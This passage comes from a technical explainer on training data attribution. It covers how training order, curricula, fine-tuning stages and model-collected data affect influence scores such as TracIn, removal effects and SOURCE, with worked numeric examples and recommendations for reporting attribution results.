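This would answer the question about twins without training on two copies. If a run contains both, removing the early copy leaves only the late one, and removing the late copy leaves only the early one. The gap between their removal effects is therefore

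$$R_{\text{early}} - R_{\text{late}} = E_{\text{early},r} - E_{\text{late},r}$$

The terms $\mu$ and $\beta_r$ cancel, leaving only the effects of place. In the three-step run, the difference is 0.219 − 0.375 = −0.156, the same gap already found between A and B.

If $\alpha_s$ varied a lot, early and late copies would differ in a predictable way, and equal credit would hide that difference, which would be useful for the next run. If $\gamma_{sr}$ varied more, one copy would matter more in each run, but which one would depend on the seed. That gap would be a real effect to someone explaining one model, but someone paying suppliers or choosing data would see it as luck. If both varied little, the copies would have nearly equal effects in every run, and a large gap in their TracIn scores would be misleading.

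Wang and colleagues use much the same arrangement in a proof, where one example can join any batch in a fixed sequence, but they don't run it as an experiment. With ten places spread evenly through training and twenty seeds, the experiment would take 20 runs without the example and 200 partial runs, each starting where the example goes in. That is equivalent to about 120 full runs per example, which is feasible for a small model. The training would have to be exactly reproducible, because otherwise random differences between runs would look like effects of place. Each place should also cover several neighbouring steps, to separate the effect of being early from the effect of joining a particular batch. The test would need both rare and common examples, since the effect of a fact that appears once may depend on its place far more than the effect of a sentence that resembles thousands of others.

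## What follows for curricula and fine-tuning

A random shuffle gives every example the same chance of appearing at any position in training, so averages over many examples can separate the effect of content from the effect of position. A curriculum removes that equal chance because the developer chooses the order. When selected documents all come last, a high score for one of them could come from its content or its position, and you can't tell which from that run's scores alone.

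### Separating a source from its place

Suppose source P supplies a record with target 1 and source Q one with target 0.8. The test example has target 1, so P's record is the better match. As in the three-step run, $w$ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and C, with target 0, comes in the middle. The curriculum always puts P first and Q last. The table also includes a run with P and Q swapped.

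| Order | Record | TracInIdeal | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, Q | P (first) | 0.375 | 0.067 |
| P, C, Q | Q (last) | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Q, C, P | Q (first) | 0.320 | 0.045 |
| Q, C, P | P (last) | 0.240 | 0.240 |

A developer who had only the original run would get contradictory rankings, since P's TracInIdeal score is more than twice Q's, while Q's removal effect is two and a half times P's. Both rankings reverse after the swap, so TracInIdeal gives more credit to whichever record came first, and the removal effect gives more to whichever came last.

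Comparing the two runs separates the effect of a record's place from the effect of its content. By removal effect, the last record scores 0.101 higher than the first in the original run and 0.195 higher in the swapped run. The first gap is the advantage of the last place plus the advantage of Q's content over P's, and the second is the same advantage of place minus that of content. Solving for both gives an advantage of 0.148 for the last place and −0.047 for Q's content. The same calculation with TracInIdeal gives −0.143 and −0.063. P is therefore the better source under both scores, but being last raises a record's removal effect and lowers its TracInIdeal score.

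Interleaving the sources can give similar information in a single run. Suppose each source supplies two copies of its record and the order is P, Q, C, P, Q. The removal effects are 0.009 for the early P and 0.005 for the early Q, then 0.060 for the late P and 0.021 for the late Q. Two neighbouring copies of the same record would have equal effects here, so the difference within each pair comes from content, and P has the larger effect in both pairs. For each source, the late copy has at least four times the effect of the early one.

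A developer could learn this by moving a small random share of each source into the other's place in the curriculum and comparing the moved examples with those that stayed. This would disturb the model much less than reversing the whole curriculum. The comparison would have to cover many examples and several seeds because individual effects are so noisy.

An example's place in the training order also determines which training settings apply to it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, trained a small network on the same handwritten digits throughout but cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 at step 30. This lowered the estimated effect of the later updates, as did cutting the momentum instead.

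### When all the data come last

Fine-tuning is the limiting case of a curriculum, because all its data come after everything else. Many studies trace only this stage, which is short enough to record in full. Doing so loses no information about the fine-tuning examples, because the effect of removing one depends on the parameters at its own step and the updates that follow, all of which are part of fine-tuning.

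But the scores then divide up only the fall in loss since fine-tuning began. If A in the two-step run is pretraining and B is fine-tuning, tracing only the second stage gives B 0.094 and leaves out the earlier fall of 0.375. This matters most when the stages depend on each other. A pretrained model may be poor at following instructions until it sees a few thousand examples of them, and those examples would get nearly all the credit for the skill, even though they would teach an untrained network very little.

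Examples seen later in fine-tuning only sometimes have more influence. When Wang and colleagues trained a pretrained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text instead of the Pile, the late rise in influence came back. They suggest that three epochs on the smaller Wikipedia dataset led the model to overfit.

When an example appears in both pretraining and fine-tuning, removing only the fine-tuning use shows what fine-tuning on it added to a model that had already seen it. In the two-step run, that effect is 0.094. Removing both uses raises the test loss by 0.469, which measures how much the finished model depends on the example at all.

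Adding up the effects of removing each use separately is a poor estimate of the effect of removing both, because the remaining use makes up for the missing one. Wang and colleagues propose summing their embeddings over repeated uses and over whole datasets, but they warn that accuracy may fall as the group grows. It is safer to give each use its own score, labelled with its training stage, and to measure the effect of removing all the uses together.

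Often nobody knows whether the pretraining data contained the same material. Yu and colleagues used invented facts, some attached to newly added vocabulary, which avoids this problem. For pretraining, *Under the Influence* (2026) describes how to verify directly that a model learned a property from the data under study, by training one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those data.

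### Scoring examples across several stages

Influence functions cannot distinguish between training stages. When applied to the pooled data from both stages, they assume that the final parameters minimise the loss on all of it. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, point out that this assumption may fail because fine-tuning can make the model forget earlier data. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and applies roughly the same calculation as influence functions to each one.

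For a run with pretraining as segment 1 and fine-tuning as segment 2, it works as follows:

1. Save a few checkpoints in each segment $k$. Average the gradient of the example $z$ over them to get $\bar g_k$, and the Hessian of the training loss to get $\bar H_k$.
2. Record the number of steps $K_k$ and the average learning rate $\bar\eta_k$.
3. Estimate what $z$ has contributed by the end of its own segment: $\bar r_k = (I - e^{-\bar\eta_k K_k \bar H_k})\, \bar H_k^{-1}\, \bar g_k$.
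4. For each later segment, multiply by $\bar S_k = e^{-\bar\eta_k K_k \bar H_k}$, which gives the part of an earlier contribution that survives that segment.
5. Take the dot product with the final test gradient and divide by the number of examples in the segment that contained $z$.

If the pretraining set has $N_1$ examples and the fine-tuning set has $N_2$, the two scores are

$$\text{pretraining: } \frac{1}{N_1} \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z')^\top \bar S_2\, \bar r_1 \qquad\qquad \text{fine-tuning: } \frac{1}{N_2} \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z')^\top \bar r_2$$

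Suppose fine-tuning lasts 1,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.0001. About 90% of a pretraining example's contribution remains in a direction where the loss has curvature 1, but less than 1% remains where the curvature is 50.

Two copies in different stages therefore usually get different scores. Copies in the same stage always get the same score, because SOURCE averages over the steps at which an example could have appeared, regardless of when it did. This matches the earlier proposal to average only over the part of the order that was random. Bae and colleagues chose this averaging for practical reasons, since an example's effect on any single run is noisy and tracing every step takes too much memory.

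With one segment, SOURCE is close to an ordinary influence function that adds $1/(\bar\eta K)$ to every curvature. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, which takes about six times the computation of influence functions with the same Hessian approximation. On models of up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for models trained in several stages or stopped before convergence.

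SOURCE's main weakness is that it averages within segments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes SOURCE as assuming that gradients and curvature are stationary and independent within each segment. Gradients shrink quickly early in pretraining, so treating all of pretraining as one segment would hide the very high influence of the first few thousand steps. More segments would help, but each needs its own checkpoints.

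Zhang and colleagues score whole training stages instead of individual examples. A stage's effect is the final model's performance minus the performance it would have had if training had skipped that stage's updates. They estimate this by tracing each update in the stage through the rest of training, including the effects of momentum and weight decay, and adding up the results.

To test it, they trained models in three stages on different data, then retrained them, leaving out each stage in turn. The table gives the correlation, across test examples, between the estimated and actual effects.

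| Data | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The results for faces fit the expectation that errors build up over later updates, but those for X-rays don't, so distance from the end can't be the only source of error. Skipping all of pretraining would be a much harder case. The error bound Zhang and colleagues prove grows with the square of the changes the stage made, and a network fine-tuned from random parameters would have little in common with the real model.

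### Choosing data by phase

If data matter more in some phases of training, developers can concentrate data selection in those phases. In Wang and colleagues' test on Pythia-410M, skipping selection between steps 2,000 and 20,000 lost only 4% of its benefit. They estimate that this cut the extra computation needed for selection more than fivefold.

Their other figures imply a much smaller saving. The first 2,000 steps were less than 4% of training, so the run must have had more than 50,000 steps, and selection would have been active for at least 64% of them. If selection takes the same computation at each step, stopping it early would save at most 36% of that computation. The result still suggests that the middle of the low-influence period is the best time to stop selecting.

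Developers must also decide how far ahead to look when they score a candidate. Deng and colleagues compared several horizons. At step $t$, their procedure draws a pool of candidates, estimates how much each would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trains on the best ones. With $K = 0$, a candidate's score reflects only its immediate effect, as in TracIn. With $K$ equal to all the remaining steps, the score estimates the removal effect, which nobody can compute during training. Developers can instead work offline: finish a reference run, score every example over the whole run, and train again from scratch on the best.

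Deng and colleagues tried both approaches on two small image networks and on Llama 3.2-1B, which they fine-tuned on the Tulu 3 and Alpaca instruction sets. Short horizons matched or beat offline selection in all four settings, with $K = 2$ for Llama and 5 or 10 for the image networks. A longer horizon captures more of an example's later effect but accumulates more error. On handwritten digits, the best horizon they tried rose from 5 to 10 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001. They acknowledge that offline selection can still be competitive or better when the learning rate is small, training is short, or the model is late in fine-tuning.

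Short horizons may also do well for another reason. Online selection compares only candidates for the same step, and identical candidates get equal credit there under any of these scores. Offline selection ranks examples that the reference run used at different steps, so an example may be chosen because of when that run used it, then used at a different step in the next run. Someone who selects data online can therefore take full account of timing without deciding whether an early copy deserves more credit than a late one.

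### When the model shapes its later data

Online selection uses the model's current gradients to choose the next training examples, so removing one early example could change every later batch. This dependence is even stronger in reinforcement learning.

Removal can then mean replay, which keeps the recorded data, or recollection, in which the altered model gathers new data. The two agree if the later data don't depend on the model. When they do depend on it, Rege shows that a small change in an example's weight has the effect

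$$\text{recollection} = \text{average replay} + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\, F(c)$$

Here $c$ is a possible sequence of later data, $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes with the example's weight, and $F(c)$ is the final result if $c$ occurs. Replay leaves out the sum.

Rege's two-round problem shows how the missing term can reverse the sign. The learner initially picks option 1 with probability 0.25 and option 0 otherwise. In the first round, it picks option 1 and gets a reward. After a reward, the learner raises the chosen option's log-odds by the learning rate divided by that option's probability before the update, so less likely choices get larger increases. With a first learning rate of $(\ln 3)/4$, the probability of option 1 rises from 0.25 to exactly 0.5.

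Option 1 always pays, and option 0 pays almost as reliably. The second learning rate can be any number above 1. If it is 2 and option 0 pays 99% of the time, the probability of option 1 after the second round is:

| Second round | With the first update | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1, reward | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Option 0, reward | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Option 0, no reward | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Replay compares the two columns row by row. In the first two rows, which cover 99.5% of cases, the first update leaves the learner favouring option 1 less. Weighted by how often the real learner would encounter each row, the average is 0.502 with the update and 0.512 without it. The first reward therefore seems to have turned the learner slightly away from the better option.

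Recollection also includes the update's effect on the second choice. Without the update, the learner would pick option 1 a quarter of the time instead of half, and its average final probability would be 0.268. Under recollection, the first reward raised the probability by 0.234, while under replay it lowered it by 0.010. The unusually large learning rates here widen the gap.

More replays can't close the gap in general. Rege constructs learning problems that give identical results under replay for every possible sequence of later data, yet have different recollection effects. Reweighting can close the gap if the model affects its later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. This method weights each recorded sequence by how much more or less likely the altered model would have been to make the same choices. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set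 of prompts with a fixed grader seems to meet this condition, but conversations with users don't, because users may adapt their next question to the model's last answer. Even where the method applies, the weights multiply over many rounds, so estimates for an early example in a long run are likely to be very noisy.

A compromise is to let the altered model change its data for a limited number of rounds and then keep the data process as it was. Rege bounds the error this introduces, so one can choose the shortest window of rounds that is accurate enough. The bound is less useful for an occurrence that sent the model in a new direction, since more of its effect may come after the window.

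### Which score suits which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable score | What to do about order |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one model | Removal effect in that run | Keep the order as it was |
| Cleaning data for the next run | Removal effect averaged over seeds | Keep the stages and reshuffle within them |
| Paying contributors | Shapley value among data in the same stage | Fix the stages by contract, and average over the shuffle |
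| Designing an order | Difference between runs with the same data in different places | Vary it deliberately |

Anyone explaining a single model should remove all copies of a suspect example together, as well as one at a time. If the model influenced its own training data, replaying the recorded data without the example shows how the model learned from what it happened to see. To find out what would probably have happened without the example, the data must be collected again during retraining.

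For data cleaning, a document should be scored for the stage where the next run will use it, so a document that will stay in fine-tuning needs a score for fine-tuning. A trial is still necessary because *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data.

What data suppliers are paid depends on what they negotiate as well as on how their contribution is measured. In the latest version of their work on asymmetric Shapley values, Zheng and colleagues value a fine-tuning dataset relative to the checkpoint at which it enters, and treat datasets in the same stage as equals. This suits a buyer deciding what to add to an existing model, and it stops someone who later copies the data from sharing the original supplier's credit. It suits pretraining suppliers less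 well, because much of what their data make possible appears only after fine-tuning. Those suppliers would do better to agree on a share for each stage in advance. When the records support more than one account of how the data entered the model, Zheng and colleagues also calculate how much the payments vary between those accounts.

Scores from one run help least with designing a training order. Wang and colleagues suggest that their scores could guide curriculum design, but a removal effect measures what happens when an example is dropped, and a curriculum designer needs to know what happens when it is moved. In the run P, C, Q, the removal effects favour Q, yet moving Q out of the influential last place by swapping the two sources lowers the final test loss from 0.113 to 0.080.

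Rege argues that an attribution score isn't fully specified until one has fixed the unit that gets credit, what happens to later data, and the result being measured. For models trained in stages, a useful report of scores would disclose:

- whether each score belongs to a document or to one use of it, and how the report combines repeated uses;
- the test examples, and whether the score concerns their loss or something else;
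- which parts of the training order the developer chose and which a shuffle decided;
- the stages covered, and the checkpoint at which tracing began;
- whether removal means replaying the same data, recollecting it, or retraining with new shuffles;
- the optimiser and learning-rate schedule, whether the formula matches them, and whether it divides scores by the learning rate;
- how well the scores predicted retraining, with separate figures for early and late examples, and how much they varied between seeds.

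An outsider checking the scores needs the training record too. Zhang and colleagues' method requires the training settings, as well as the parameters and optimiser state throughout the run. If the developer kept only the major checkpoints, the steps in between have to be reconstructed, and the report should identify the scores that depend on reconstruction.
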